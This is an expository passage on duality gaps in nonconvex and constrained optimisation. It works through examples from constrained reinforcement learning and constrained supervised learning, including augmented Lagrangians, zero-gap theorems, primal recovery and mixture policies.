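Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, tightened the bound by replacing m + 1 with the number of constraints that can hold with equality at once, which is at most m. They also showed that this bound can't be tightened further in general, using an example with n projects. Each project adds 1 to the objective being minimized unless it receives a full unit of funding, in which case it adds nothing. A total budget B just under 1 can't complete any project, so P* = n. The dual value is n − B, as if a fraction B of one project were complete. The gap is therefore B, which approaches the nonconvexity of a single project,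 1, as B approaches 1. *Refined Shapley-Folkman Lemma and Its Application in Duality Gap Estimation* (2016) derives another estimate from a finer measure of nonconvexity. *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017) restates the result as a sum over only the terms that need an average, those for which the relaxed solution is not at an extreme point.

All of these bounds allow a constant total gap, as in the 101 copies. Dey and Xu prove that for smooth terms the total gap itself tends to zero as the number of terms grows, under mild assumptions. In a small example, each of n terms has the objective x⁴ − x² − x, and the x values must sum to at most zero. At a price of 1, each term becomes x⁴ − x², which has two equally good minima at x = ±0.707, so D* = −n/4. With one term, the best feasible choice is x = 0 and the gap is 0.25. With 101 terms, putting 51 at the upper minimum and 50 at the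 lower one exceeds the limit by 0.707, and moving each term down by 0.007 removes the excess. Near a smooth minimum, the objective rises with the square of the move, so the 101 moves together add only about 0.01, and the gap is at most that. This doesn't work for the cosine copies, because their best choices lie at the ends of the range, where even a tiny move raises the objective at least in proportion to its size.

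These theorems compare values, and finding a good solution takes more work. In Udell and Boyd's example, suppose the budget is between n − 1 and n. Spreading it evenly is optimal for the convexified problem, in which the convex envelope replaces each term's cost, but it completes no project, so its actual cost is n. Funding n − 1 projects fully costs 1. Both plans have the same convexified value, so that value doesn't show which is better. To find a plan like the second, Udell and Boyd minimise a randomly chosen linear function over all solutions of the convexified problem, which picks out a corner with probability one. Dubois-Taine and d'Aspremont instead build a solution using only the dual value and a way to solve each term's priced problem.

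They also correct Udell and Boyd, whose analysis tacitly assumes that each term's variable may take any value in a convex range. A power station that must be either off or above some minimum output breaks this assumption, and its nonconvexity is infinite under the usual definition. A bound still holds if one measures each term by the difference between its highest and lowest cost, and if rounding can't break the shared constraint. For example, if the convexified solution puts a station below its minimum output, the operator can run it at the minimum, and total supply still covers demand.

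The gap depends as much on the number of constraints as on the number of terms. If each of the 101 cosine copies had its own limit, sin xᵢ ≤ 0.5, the total gap would be 101 × 0.366, or about 37. Pooling the limit made the gap small, and it lets half the copies exceed what would have been their individual share.

### A curved charge

The augmented Lagrangian attacks the gap directly by replacing the straight line with a curve. For an inequality constraint, it charges

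λg(x) + ½ρg(x)² as long as λ + ρg(x) ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2ρ) otherwise.

The second case caps the credit for slack. *Variational Analysis of a Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Optimization Problem* (2024) obtains this function by adding ½ρu² to the problem in which u perturbs the constraint. For a given price λ and a given ρ, the dual function is the minimum over u of P(u) + λu + ½ρu². On the graph, a downward-opening parabola now slides up from below, and a larger ρ makes it narrower. A narrow enough parabola fits under the arch of the quarter circle and touches it in the middle.

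For the cosine problem with ε = 0.5, the best dual value rises with ρ as follows:

| ρ | Best price | Dual value | Gap | x that minimises the augmented Lagrangian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.366 | 0 or π/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.241 | 0 or π/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.116 | 0 or π/2 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.866 | 0 | π/6 |

Weak duality still holds, so the dual value can't overshoot the constrained optimum. *Convergence analysis of primal-dual augmented Lagrangian methods and duality theory* (2024) proves weak duality for a broad family of augmented Lagrangians. At ρ = 5, the right price is the multiplier from the local conditions, 0.577, which is the same price that led to the violating point under the ordinary Lagrangian.

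For the parabola to touch the graph at u = 0, some price λ must satisfy

P(u) ≥ P(0) − λu − ½ρu² for every u.

In this example, the u that requires the largest ρ is the one that loosens the limit to 1. It requires ρ to be at least 2/((1 − ε)√(1 − ε²)), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1, 4.6 for ε = 0.5 and 16.7 for ε = 0.8. This threshold depends on the problem, as the correct price does in a convex problem, but any larger ρ also works, so overestimating it does much less harm than overestimating a fixed price.

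R. Tyrrell Rockafellar developed the general theory in the 1970s. If some downward parabola lies below the whole graph of P, and P does not jump down when the limit loosens by an arbitrarily small amount, then the dual value approaches P* as ρ grows. In the earlier problem of minimising exp(−x) subject to x²/y ≤ 0, P does jump down in this way, so the gap stays at 1 for every ρ.

Ramirez and colleagues cite a weaker, local result. It applies to a local solution where the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent and the second-order sufficient conditions hold. The second-order conditions roughly mean that the Lagrangian curves upwards in any direction that leaves the binding constraints unchanged to first order. For a large enough ρ, the augmented Lagrangian is then strictly convex in x at that solution, even if the ordinary Lagrangian is not. Gradient methods that start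 close enough to the solution can converge to it.

Making the constrained solution a local minimum of the augmented Lagrangian takes a smaller ρ than making it the global minimum. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.577, the augmented Lagrangian curves upwards at π/6 once ρ exceeds 1.54, but π/6 becomes the global minimum only when ρ exceeds about 4.6. At ρ = 2, the augmented Lagrangian is 0.866 at π/6 and 0.539 at π/2. A perfect global solver would therefore return π/2, which violates the constraint, while gradient descent started near π/6 would find the constrained solution.

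Ramirez and colleagues tested recovery on this problem at eight limits, ε = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8. After 10,000 iterations, x matched arcsin ε to all three significant figures in every case. They label the method an augmented Lagrangian, but the runs actually used the ordinary one with a controller that sets the price from the current violation as well as the accumulated total. They treat the two as equivalent, and both damp the oscillation that plain price updates would produce. The result confirms that a changing price can reach a point that no fixed price selects. It is also about the easiest possible test, with one variable, one constraint and a known answer. (The paper's training experiments on classifiers have no such known answer to check against.)

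### Neither remedy guarantees a global optimum for a neural network

The Shapley–Folkman bounds require terms with separate variables. A training loss is a sum over thousands or millions of examples, but every example's loss depends on the same weights. The weights can't be set one way for half the examples and another way for the rest, as the fifty copies at π/2 and the fifty at 0 would require. The whole loss therefore counts as a single term in the theorem, and its nonconvexity may be very large.

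The two remedies also interfere with each other. With an ordinary price, a separable problem splits into n small problems that one can solve independently. Squaring the total violation creates products of terms from different small problems, so one can no longer solve them independently.

The difficulty with the augmented Lagrangian is minimising it over x. Rockafellar's theorem compares P* with its global minimum, which for a neural network is as impractical to find as the global minimum of the ordinary Lagrangian. The local theorem does not require the global minimum, but it applies only near a locally optimal solution. A network may have many such solutions, some much worse than others.

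Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) faced these difficulties in *Every Sample Counts*, where they fine-tuned small language models with a separate limit for each training example. They chose an augmented Lagrangian because neural networks are nonconvex, so they couldn't rely on ordinary strong duality. Their method converges to an optimal pair of multipliers and penalty if the penalty coefficient is large enough, but they acknowledge that the necessary size is unknown in advance. Like other primal-dual methods, theirs takes only a few gradient steps at each price. Their experimental results changed little with the coefficient. This makes the coefficient easier to choose, but it doesn't show how close the models came to P*, which nobody knows how to compute for a language model. A trained model could satisfy every limit and still perform far worse than the best model that does.

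## Duality theorems for machine learning and reinforcement learning

The cosine problem had a duality gap because its perturbation function was not convex, and choosing between two solutions by coin toss closed the gap. Some learning problems are nonconvex in the policy or the network weights but don't need this randomization. Their perturbation functions are convex because a single policy or model can already produce the averages that randomizing between solutions would give.

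### Averaging visits instead of policies

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state process that illustrates this if we leave out the uncertainty the paper adds. We can think of the states as a machine running and the same machine under maintenance. Each step of running earns 1. While the machine runs, the operator either carries on or requests maintenance, and half of all requests succeed. Maintenance takes one step, and then the machine runs again. The constraint sets a minimum for the expected amount of maintenance.

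Later steps count for less. Step t has weight γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, is ½ here and t starts at zero. The weights add up to 2, so discounted earnings and discounted maintenance always add up to 2 as well. A policy is just the probability q of requesting maintenance while the machine runs:

| q | Expected earnings | Expected maintenance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4/9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
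| 1/2 | 1.778 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Averaging the first and last policies gives q = ½, but this policy's results are not the average of the two policies' results. Earnings are a curved function of q, which makes the problem nonconvex. The policy with q = 4/9 achieves the average, 1.8 and 0.2.

We can find that policy by averaging visits instead of probabilities. With q = 0, the machine spends all its discounted time running with no request. With q = 1, it spends 0.8 of its time running with a request and 0.2 under maintenance. The average of the two is 0.5 running without a request, 0.4 running with one, and 0.1 under maintenance. The machine runs for 0.9 of the time in total, so the policy with q = 0.4/0.9 = 4/9 produces exactly these shares.

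In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain, Chamon and colleagues prove the general result using a policy's occupation measure, which is the share of discounted time the policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these shares, since each is a sum of (amount per visit) × (share of visits), up to a constant factor. Vivek Borkar showed in 1988 that the set of shares that policies can attain is convex. So given the best policies for two different cost limits, some third policy achieves the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. That policy meets the halfway limit, so the best reward at that limit is at least the average of the two best rewards. This makes the perturbation function of the maximisation problem concave, which is the convex case with the sign reversed.

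The theorem also assumes that the rewards and costs per step are bounded and that Slater's condition holds. Under these assumptions, the duality gap is zero. Ma and colleagues trace the result for standard CMDPs to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The policies considered are all rules that choose an action, possibly at random, based only on the current state.

This shows that the two optimal values are equal, but it doesn't identify an optimal policy. If the machine needs at least 0.2 of maintenance, the right price is 1, and both optimal values are 1.8. But at that price, a unit of maintenance is worth exactly the earnings it costs, so every policy in the table maximises the Lagrangian, including the one that never requests maintenance, which violates the constraint.

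### Policies that a network can represent

A network with a fixed number of weights can't represent every policy. Let ε be the approximation error, defined so that for every policy some setting of the weights comes within ε of it in every state, adding up the differences in probability over all actions. Write D_θ for the dual value when only the network's policies are allowed. The bound of Paternain and colleagues is

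P* ≥ D_θ ≥ P* − (B₀ + ΛB) × ε/(1 − γ).

B₀ is the largest reward per step, B is the largest amount per step that counts towards any constraint, and Λ is the sum of the optimal prices when every limit is tightened slightly to leave room for the approximation error. If no policy can meet the tightened limits, Λ is infinite and the bound gives no information.

The formula is correct if P* and D_θ are discounted averages, meaning discounted sums multiplied by 1 − γ. Paternain and colleagues state it for the sums themselves, which need another factor of 1/(1 − γ) because small errors in single actions matter more when the agent has more future reward to lose. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it makes a wrong move, which permanently ends its rewards. Let γ be 0.99, and suppose every network policy has at least a 0.0005 probability of a wrong move at each step, so that ε = 0.001.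 The best policy collects 100 and the best network policy about 95.3, a loss of about 4.7. The printed formula allows a loss of only 0.1, while the corrected one allows 10.

The size of ε depends on what the network outputs. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance, so they can't approximate every policy. If the best policy steers hard left half the time and hard right half the time, a bell curve can't approximate it, no matter how many layers the network uses to compute the mean.

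They tested the theory on a grid where an agent has to reach a goal by one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they solved the relaxed problem exactly for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per multiplier, it shrank more slowly and only to near zero. Forcing the agent to treat neighbouring squares alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent failed to learn a successful policy. These results fit the theorem, but the problem is small enough for a shortest-path algorithm to solve.

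### Policies without randomness

Engineers often don't want a controller that acts at random. If the machine's operator must either always request maintenance or never request it, only the first choice meets a requirement of 0.2, and it earns 1.6. The dual value is still 1.8, so the gap is 0.2.

Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) prove in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* that the duality gap is zero for deterministic policies if states and actions are continuous, Slater's condition holds for some deterministic policy, and the process is non-atomic. A process is non-atomic if neither the starting distribution nor any transition gives positive probability to a single state.

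Non-atomic noise can replace the coin. Suppose the machine's temperature fluctuates continuously. A rule that requests maintenance only when the temperature falls in certain narrow bands, which together cover 4/9 of its distribution, is deterministic but has much the same effect as requesting maintenance at random with probability 4/9. The proof uses two properties that hold under these conditions: deterministic policies attain the same pairs of expected reward and expected cost as randomized ones, and these pairs form a convex set.

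Rozada and colleagues consider their assumption mild because physical systems usually have continuous noise. That is a fair point about the noise, but the theorem also allows every function from states to actions, including ones that switch back and forth between actions across tiny differences in state. A smooth network may be unable to represent the function that closes the duality gap. Rozada and colleagues warn that finding an optimal policy can be difficult even when the optimal Lagrange multiplier is known.

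### Uncertain dynamics

The zero-gap theorem assumes that the same transition probabilities determine both the reward and the cost. Ma and colleagues drop this assumption in their version of the two-state process, where the probability that a request succeeds can be anywhere between ¼ and ¾ and the policy has to do well in the worst case. The worst case for earnings is ¾, because the machine then stops more often, while the worst case for the maintenance requirement is ¼.

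Never requesting maintenance gives worst-case earnings of 2 and worst-case maintenance of 0. Always requesting it gives 1.455 and 0.222. Suppose the requirement is 0.1, which is 45% of the way from 0 to 0.222. The dual value is then 1.755, which is 45% of the way from 2 to 1.455. No policy achieves both figures, because q must be at least 0.421 to reach 0.1 in the worst case for maintenance and at most 0.373 to earn 1.755 in the worst case for earnings. The best feasible policy has q = 0.421 and earns 1.727, which leaves a gap of 0.027.

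These figures come from the paper's formulas, but the paper reports a gap of 21/22 for a requirement of 1. That gap can't be right, because by the same formulas no policy guarantees more than 2/9 of maintenance, so a requirement of 1 is infeasible. The corrected example still shows that a robust CMDP can have a positive gap. Its gap is under 2% of the dual value, and it doesn't show how large gaps are in realistic problems.

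Tossing a coin before the machine starts to choose between the two extreme policies would attain both averages and close the gap. According to Ma and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality in 2024 for a policy class of this kind, where the agent draws one deterministic policy at the start of each round. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of policies. In an ordinary CMDP the distinction doesn't affect the gap, since randomising at every step can reproduce the averages of a single draw at the start. Ma and colleagues add that a positive gap does not rule out a primal-dual algorithm reaching the global optimum.

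### Supervised learning and the freedom to choose by input

In supervised learning, the difficulty was that every example's loss depends on the same weights. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gets around this by first choosing the function from inputs to outputs directly, from a much larger class. The goal is still to minimise an average loss while keeping other average losses below their limits. The paper shows that this functional problem has no duality gap, then adds up the errors introduced by returning to a finite network and a finite sample.

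For nonconvex losses, the first step needs two conditions besides Slater's. The data must be non-atomic, meaning that no single input has positive probability given any label. The class of functions must also be decomposable, meaning that for any two functions in the class and any set of inputs, the class contains the function that equals the first on that set and the second everywhere else.

The cosine problem shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a model outputs an angle x between 0 and π/2 for every input, and we minimise the average of cos x while keeping the average of sin x at or below 0.5. A decomposable class contains the function that gives π/2 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half. This function meets the limit, and its average cosine is 0.5, which equals the dual value. If one input had all the probability, the model could use only one angle, and the gap of 0.366 would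 return. The gap would also return for a model that must give the same answer to every input, even with non-atomic data. The theorem covers classification, where the number of labels is finite, and Chamon and colleagues extend it to regression under a stronger continuity assumption.

Their bound for a finite network trained on a finite sample is

|P* − D̂| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ).

D̂ is the dual value computed from the sample. M limits how fast the losses change with the output. The network can match any function in the larger class to within an average distance of ν, the approximation error. ζ is the sampling error, which typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples. Δ is the largest sum of optimal prices among the versions of the problem in the proof. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and some model beats every limit by a margin of 0.1, Δ can be as large as 10. With Δ = 10, Mν = 0.01 and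 ζ = 0.02, the bound is 0.33, which is weak for a loss that can't exceed 1.

Sampling causes more trouble for constraints than for an ordinary loss. Chamon and colleagues construct a problem with two candidate models that both satisfy the true constraints. The better model has half the loss of the other but satisfies both constraints with equality, so any sampling error violates one of them. A method that enforces the sampled constraints exactly will therefore reject the better model with probability one, however large the sample. Constraints on small groups have a related problem, because ζ for a group depends on how many examples the group has.

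The approximation error ν is an even bigger problem, because in the nonconvex case it has to hold for every function that cutting and pasting can produce, including functions that alternate between two outputs in arbitrarily fine stripes. An ordinary network with a fixed number of weights can't reproduce all of these. If the two outputs are 0 and 1, its average error on the finest stripes is about ½, no better than outputting ½ everywhere. Taken literally, the theorem therefore gives no small bound for any fixed network with nonconvex losses.

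A weaker version of the argument avoids this conflict. Bounding the gap requires a good approximation of only the solution to the functional problem with slightly tighter limits. In the cosine example, any half of the inputs works, so the network can put the boundary wherever it is easiest to represent. For a real task, nobody knows how complicated that solution is. There is no conflict if the losses are convex in the model's output, as squared error and cross-entropy are, because the proof then doesn't need decomposability.

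### How infeasible the solution can be

We can infer little about the trained model from a small duality gap. Chamon and colleagues prove that, at the optimal multipliers, some minimiser of the sampled Lagrangian exceeds each limit by at most the sampling error. But the Lagrangian may have other minimisers, and Chamon and colleagues state that their algorithm's final model need not be near-optimal or even approximately feasible.

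Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, prove a bound for every minimiser at the optimal price. It requires stronger assumptions. All losses must be convex in the model's output, and the objective must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The functional problem then has a single Lagrangian minimiser at the optimal price, and that minimiser is feasible. The question becomes how far the network's constraint values can be from those of this ideal solution. The squared distance is at most

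2βMν(1 + Λ)(1 + √(β/μ))²,

where Λ is now the sum of the network's optimal prices. β and μ are the largest and smallest curvature of the functional problem's dual function between its own optimal price and the network's. Their ratio, β/μ, is the condition number.

The condition number matters because the network's optimal price differs from the ideal one. The approximation error shifts the dual value slightly, and if the dual function is nearly flat at its peak (small μ), that small shift can go with a large shift in price. The slope of the dual function at any price equals the constraint value of the minimiser at that price, so if the slope changes quickly (large β), a shift in price means a large change in the constraint value.

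Suppose the dual value is off by 0.005. If β and μ are both 1, the price and the constraint can each be off by 0.1. If μ is 0.01 instead, the price can be off by 1, and the bound on the constraint violation also rises to 1. That bound may be far too pessimistic, because it multiplies two worst cases that need not occur together. It also depends on the square root of ν, while the bound on the gap depends on ν itself. Reducing the bound on the violation to a tenth therefore requires reducing the approximation error to a hundredth.

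Elenter and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. They trained a small network to predict reoffending, with constraints on how much its predictions could change when the recorded race or gender changed. After accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would usually give an infeasible model. But the last model's constraint values were close to those of a predictor that drew a saved model at random for each prediction, and increasing the model's capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten. Frequent small violations are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only approximate feasibility.

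The bound doesn't cover everything in the 2021 paper. It excludes nonconvex losses, such as a direct count of errors, and assumes exact averages over the whole population. Elenter and colleagues leave sampling error to future work.

### Limits that apply to every input

All these results concern constraints on averages. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can satisfy such a constraint while failing systematically on one kind of user or input. With several constraints, the model can violate different ones for different groups, so that every constraint holds on average but no group has all of them satisfied. They study pointwise constraints, which must hold for every input except a set of probability zero.

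The price then becomes a function λ(z) of the data point z. It is high where tightening the limit would worsen the objective a lot relative to how often such points occur. Rare and difficult points can therefore have very large prices, and a finite sample may contain none of them. Boero and colleagues deal with this by capping the prices, which is equivalent to letting the model break some of the limits for a fixed penalty per unit of violation. The statistical guarantee improves because the requirement is softer.

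Splitting the inputs no longer helps if the cosine problem requires sin x ≤ 0.5 for every input. Each input then has its own copy of the original problem, and the gap of 0.366 returns even with non-atomic data and a model class that contains every function. So a richer class can close the gap under pointwise constraints only if the losses are well behaved, for instance convex in the output.

For nonconvex parametrisations, Boero and colleagues show that the gap is small when the model class closely approximates its own convex hull. Recovering a model is harder. They prove that some minimiser of the Lagrangian is nearly optimal and nearly feasible, up to an extra term that depends on how far the sample violates complementary slackness, which requires a zero price or an exactly met limit at every data point. A richer model class can shrink the gap but does not control this term, and the guarantee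 is useful only if the term happens to be small. The guarantee also covers just one of the minimisers, and training may find another.

### Global optima and trained networks

These theorems all concern global optima of the Lagrangian, but training a network does not find them. Paternain and colleagues assume that the reinforcement-learning algorithm comes within δ of the global maximum at every price, and their error bound grows by δ. Chamon and colleagues make the same kind of assumption with an error ρ. The near-feasibility bound that Elenter and colleagues give for an approximately optimal price has ρ under a square root. With β = μ = 1, an error of 0.01 in minimising the Lagrangian allows constraint values to be off by 0.28, before counting approximation error.

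The usual defence is that gradient methods train large networks very well in practice. The evidence for this is strongest in ordinary training, where the loss can't be negative, so a loss near zero must be close to the global minimum. A Lagrangian with competing terms has no such known lower bound. A value of 0.4 might be the minimum, or the optimiser might have got stuck above it. If it got stuck, the value overestimates D(λ) and may not be a lower bound on P*, so it can't be used to determine the duality gap.

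Primal-dual methods also don't solve the relaxed problem before each multiplier update, a step the theorems rely on. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantees no longer hold without it, but report good results when the multiplier changes more slowly than the model.

Checking whether a particular trained model obeys a limit on an average is much easier and doesn't require duality. If losses lie between 0 and 1, testing the model on 10,000 fresh examples estimates its average loss to within about 0.01. This test doesn't show how close the model comes to P*.

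## Why a zero gap may still yield no usable policy

The theorems of the last section guarantee that the optimal price gives the right value, but we also need a policy to run. Getting from the optimal price to a feasible, near-optimal solution is called primal recovery, and it can fail even on a convex problem with one variable and no gap.

### A price that makes every choice equal

Take the problem

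minimise −x subject to x ≤ ½, with x between 0 and 1.

The solution is x = ½, so P* = −½. The Lagrangian is −x + λ(x − ½). Any price below 1 gives x = 1, which is twice the limit, and any price above 1 gives x = 0. At a price of exactly 1, the terms in x cancel and the Lagrangian equals −½ for every x. The dual value is therefore also −½, so there is no gap. But every x from 0 to 1 is a minimiser at that price, including those that break the limit.

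The graph of the perturbation function is the straight line P(u) = −½ − u. A line of slope −1 touches it along its whole length, so 1 is the correct price for every limit between 0 and 1. We therefore can't work out from the price which limit we wanted.

Learning the price doesn't solve the problem, because x then tends to jump between 1 and 0, much as it jumped between the two ends in the cosine problem. Neither value is both feasible and close to optimal, although their long-run average is ½. We could use that average here because ½ is itself an allowed x, but policies are harder to average.

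### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small decision problem with the same kind of tie. An agent monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, with a third state, R₀, between them. From R₀ it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at R₀.

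Tossing a fair coin at every state solves the problem. The agent then spends a third of its time in each state, and no policy can increase its time at R₀, because the two regions already take up two thirds.

Since these constraints set minimums, each price works as a bonus for time spent in a region. A step is worth 1 at R₀, λ₁ at R₁ and λ₂ at R₂, less a fixed charge of (λ₁ + λ₂)/3. The best policy depends on the prices as follows:

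| Prices | Best policy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both below 1 | Leave either region at once | Half the time at R₀, so the regions share too little |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay at R₁ | R₂ gets no time |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay at R₂ | R₁ gets no time |
| Both exactly 1 | Any policy | Anything the agent can achieve |

The remaining ties, such as two equal prices above 1, also leave a region short of its requirement. The optimal prices are both 1, where every step is worth 1 − ⅔ = ⅓ whatever the agent does, so the dual value is ⅓, equal to P*. But an agent that stays in R₁ forever also scores ⅓ at these prices, so the score gives a learning algorithm no basis for choosing the coin-tossing policy over that one.

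Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that some tasks can be specified with constraints but not with any fixed weighting of rewards. At prices of 1, every policy is optimal, including the solution, which they call a tautology that doesn't help find the solution.

### Why ties should be common

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use two standard facts to argue that this example isn't contrived. An ordinary decision problem, without constraints, always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, while a constrained problem often has only random optimal policies. In the monitoring problem, for instance, a deterministic policy always takes the same exit from R₀, so it never reaches the other region.

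Every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal prices. But maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary decision problem, so some deterministic policy maximises it too. If only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, that deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian without solving the constrained problem.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, but a counting argument suggests that it is normal when there are finitely many states and actions. Such a problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so their expected costs take finitely many values. If the optimal price is positive, complementary slackness requires every optimal policy to have an expected cost of exactly b, the limit. Unless some deterministic policy has that cost, every optimal policy is random. The deterministic maximiser then either exceeds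 the limit or stays below it and gives up reward. This happened with the machine that needed 0.2 units of maintenance, because neither of its deterministic policies gave exactly that amount.

In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call it the "scalarization fallacy" to treat a constrained problem as an ordinary one with a fixed multiplier, even the optimal multiplier. Fixing the optimal multiplier does work if the Lagrangian then has only one maximiser.

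### Keeping the price running during operation

The remedy that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose gives up on finding a single optimal policy and makes the prices part of the state that the agent observes. In training, they sample states and prices together and teach one policy to maximise the priced reward at whatever prices it receives. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can do this. In operation, the agent starts with prices of zero, acts for T₀ steps, and then updates each price:

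new λᵢ = old λᵢ + η × (required share − share achieved), or zero if that comes out negative.

Here η is the step size, and the share achieved is the fraction of those T₀ steps spent in region i. The update is the same subgradient rule as before, but it now runs for as long as the agent does.

A simulation of the three-state problem ran for 1,000 rounds of 10 steps each, with η = 0.5. In round 989, λ₁ passed 1, and the policy at R₁ switched from always leaving to always staying. Neither behaviour meets the requirement. No single round spent exactly a third of its time in R₁, although the average over all rounds was a third.

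The price reflects the agent's accumulated shortfall. If it starts at zero and never has to be clipped at zero, as in this simulation, the agent is λᵢT₀/η steps behind its requirement for region i. A price near 1 therefore means the agent is about 20 steps behind. After 10,000 steps that is only 0.2% of the total, and the percentage keeps shrinking, but the agent never makes up the missing steps.

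The accompanying theorem assumes that Slater's condition holds, that rewards are bounded, and that each round gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run averages. (An appendix replaces this last assumption with more technical ones.) The long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability one, and the expected average reward is at least

P* − ηB²/2,

where B bounds how far the constraint rewards can deviate from their requirements in one step. The theorem states this bound for each constraint separately, but with several constraints the proof needs a bound on the length of the whole vector of deviations. In the monitoring problem, B² is then 5/9, so η = 0.5 allows a loss of up to 0.14 from an optimum of 0.33. Reducing η to 0.01 cuts the permitted loss below 0.003, but it raises the standing deficit to about 1,000 steps per region.

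This guarantee covers the agent's whole history of actions, not any particular hour or day. It stops applying if somebody freezes the prices, because the agent then keeps whichever extreme behaviour was best at that moment. It also assumes that the policy maximises the priced reward at every price, which for a trained network depends on how well the training went. Finally, the agent must be able to measure the constraint while it operates, which is easy for time spent in a region but much harder for a harm that comes to light months later.

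In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a 10 × 10 square. The policy was a weighted sum of fixed bell-shaped functions with added noise, trained for a million iterations. The agent met all four requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. However, the objective was zero everywhere, so the test concerned only feasibility, and the requirements took up only half the agent's time, which left plenty of slack.

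An ordinary primal-dual method produces the same switching if it keeps running, but it has to relearn each behaviour. In a run of 400,000 rounds, λ₁ passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000. This delay made the temporary violations larger.

### Mixture policies and the checkpoint that gets deployed

Another way to use the average is to save every policy during training, draw one at random at deployment, and follow it for the whole run. The expected reward and cost of this mixture policy are the averages over the saved policies. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the guarantees for primal-dual methods typically apply to such mixtures. They ensure that, after enough training, the mixture's expected reward is within ε of the optimum and each expected cost exceeds its limit by at most ε.

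That guarantee is compatible with every saved policy being unacceptable. Suppose that training on the monitoring problem saved four deterministic policies in these proportions:

| Saved policy | Chance of drawing it | Time at R₀ | Time at R₁ | Time at R₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternate between R₀ and R₁ | ⅓ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Alternate between R₀ and R₂ | ⅓ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Stay at R₁ | ⅙ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
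| Stay at R₂ | ⅙ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixture | | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

The mixture is exactly optimal, but each of its four policies leaves one region unwatched. If the agent draws a new policy every morning, its average over a year will come close to the requirement. But if a company draws one policy and installs it permanently, the agent never visits one region. Deploying the last checkpoint, as people normally do, has the same result. Testing all four and choosing the best doesn't help either, because none is feasible.

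Mixtures also take a lot of storage. Saving 400,000 versions of a network with a million four-byte weights takes 1.6 terabytes. Averaging the saved weights would take less space, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the theory involves averaging policies, not their parameters. Averaging action probabilities at each step is also different from drawing one policy for the whole run. In the earlier maintenance machine example, the policy halfway between two others didn't produce the average of their results.

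The same averaging affects guarantees about the training period. Researchers often measure an algorithm by its regret, the total shortfall it accumulates over many episodes. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual version lets a safety margin in one episode offset a violation in another. An algorithm that alternates between overly cautious and unsafe episodes can therefore have zero regret while breaking the limit every second episode. In their example, a self-driving vehicle that crashes into a wall can't undo the crash by driving too carefully in the next episode. They use strong regret instead, which counts only the violations.

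### Making the solution unique

A tie disappears if we change the problem slightly so that only one choice is best. In the example at the start of this section, add ½τx² to the objective, where τ is a small positive number. The minimiser of the Lagrangian is now

x = (1 − λ)/τ, cut off at 0 and 1.

With τ = 0.1, a price of 0.95 gives the unique solution x = ½, but x is sensitive to the price. An error of 0.01 in λ moves x by 0.1, and with τ = 0.01 the same error would move it by a full unit, which is its entire range. A smaller τ keeps the altered problem closer to the original but requires a more accurate price, and finding that price takes smaller steps and many more of them.

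For policies, the usual addition is a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the actions are. It makes the best policy at each price unique and random. In the monitoring problem with both prices at 1, the priced reward is the same for every policy, so the bonus alone determines which is best. The bonus is largest for a fair coin at every state, which is also the solution because the example is symmetric. If the regions needed 40% and 30% of the time, the prices would have to settle slightly away from 1 to bias the coin.

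The entropy bonus also smooths the dual function, so that it has a slope everywhere. Lu and colleagues explain that without the bonus, the function may have a corner wherever several policies tie, and a gradient method has no single slope to follow there.

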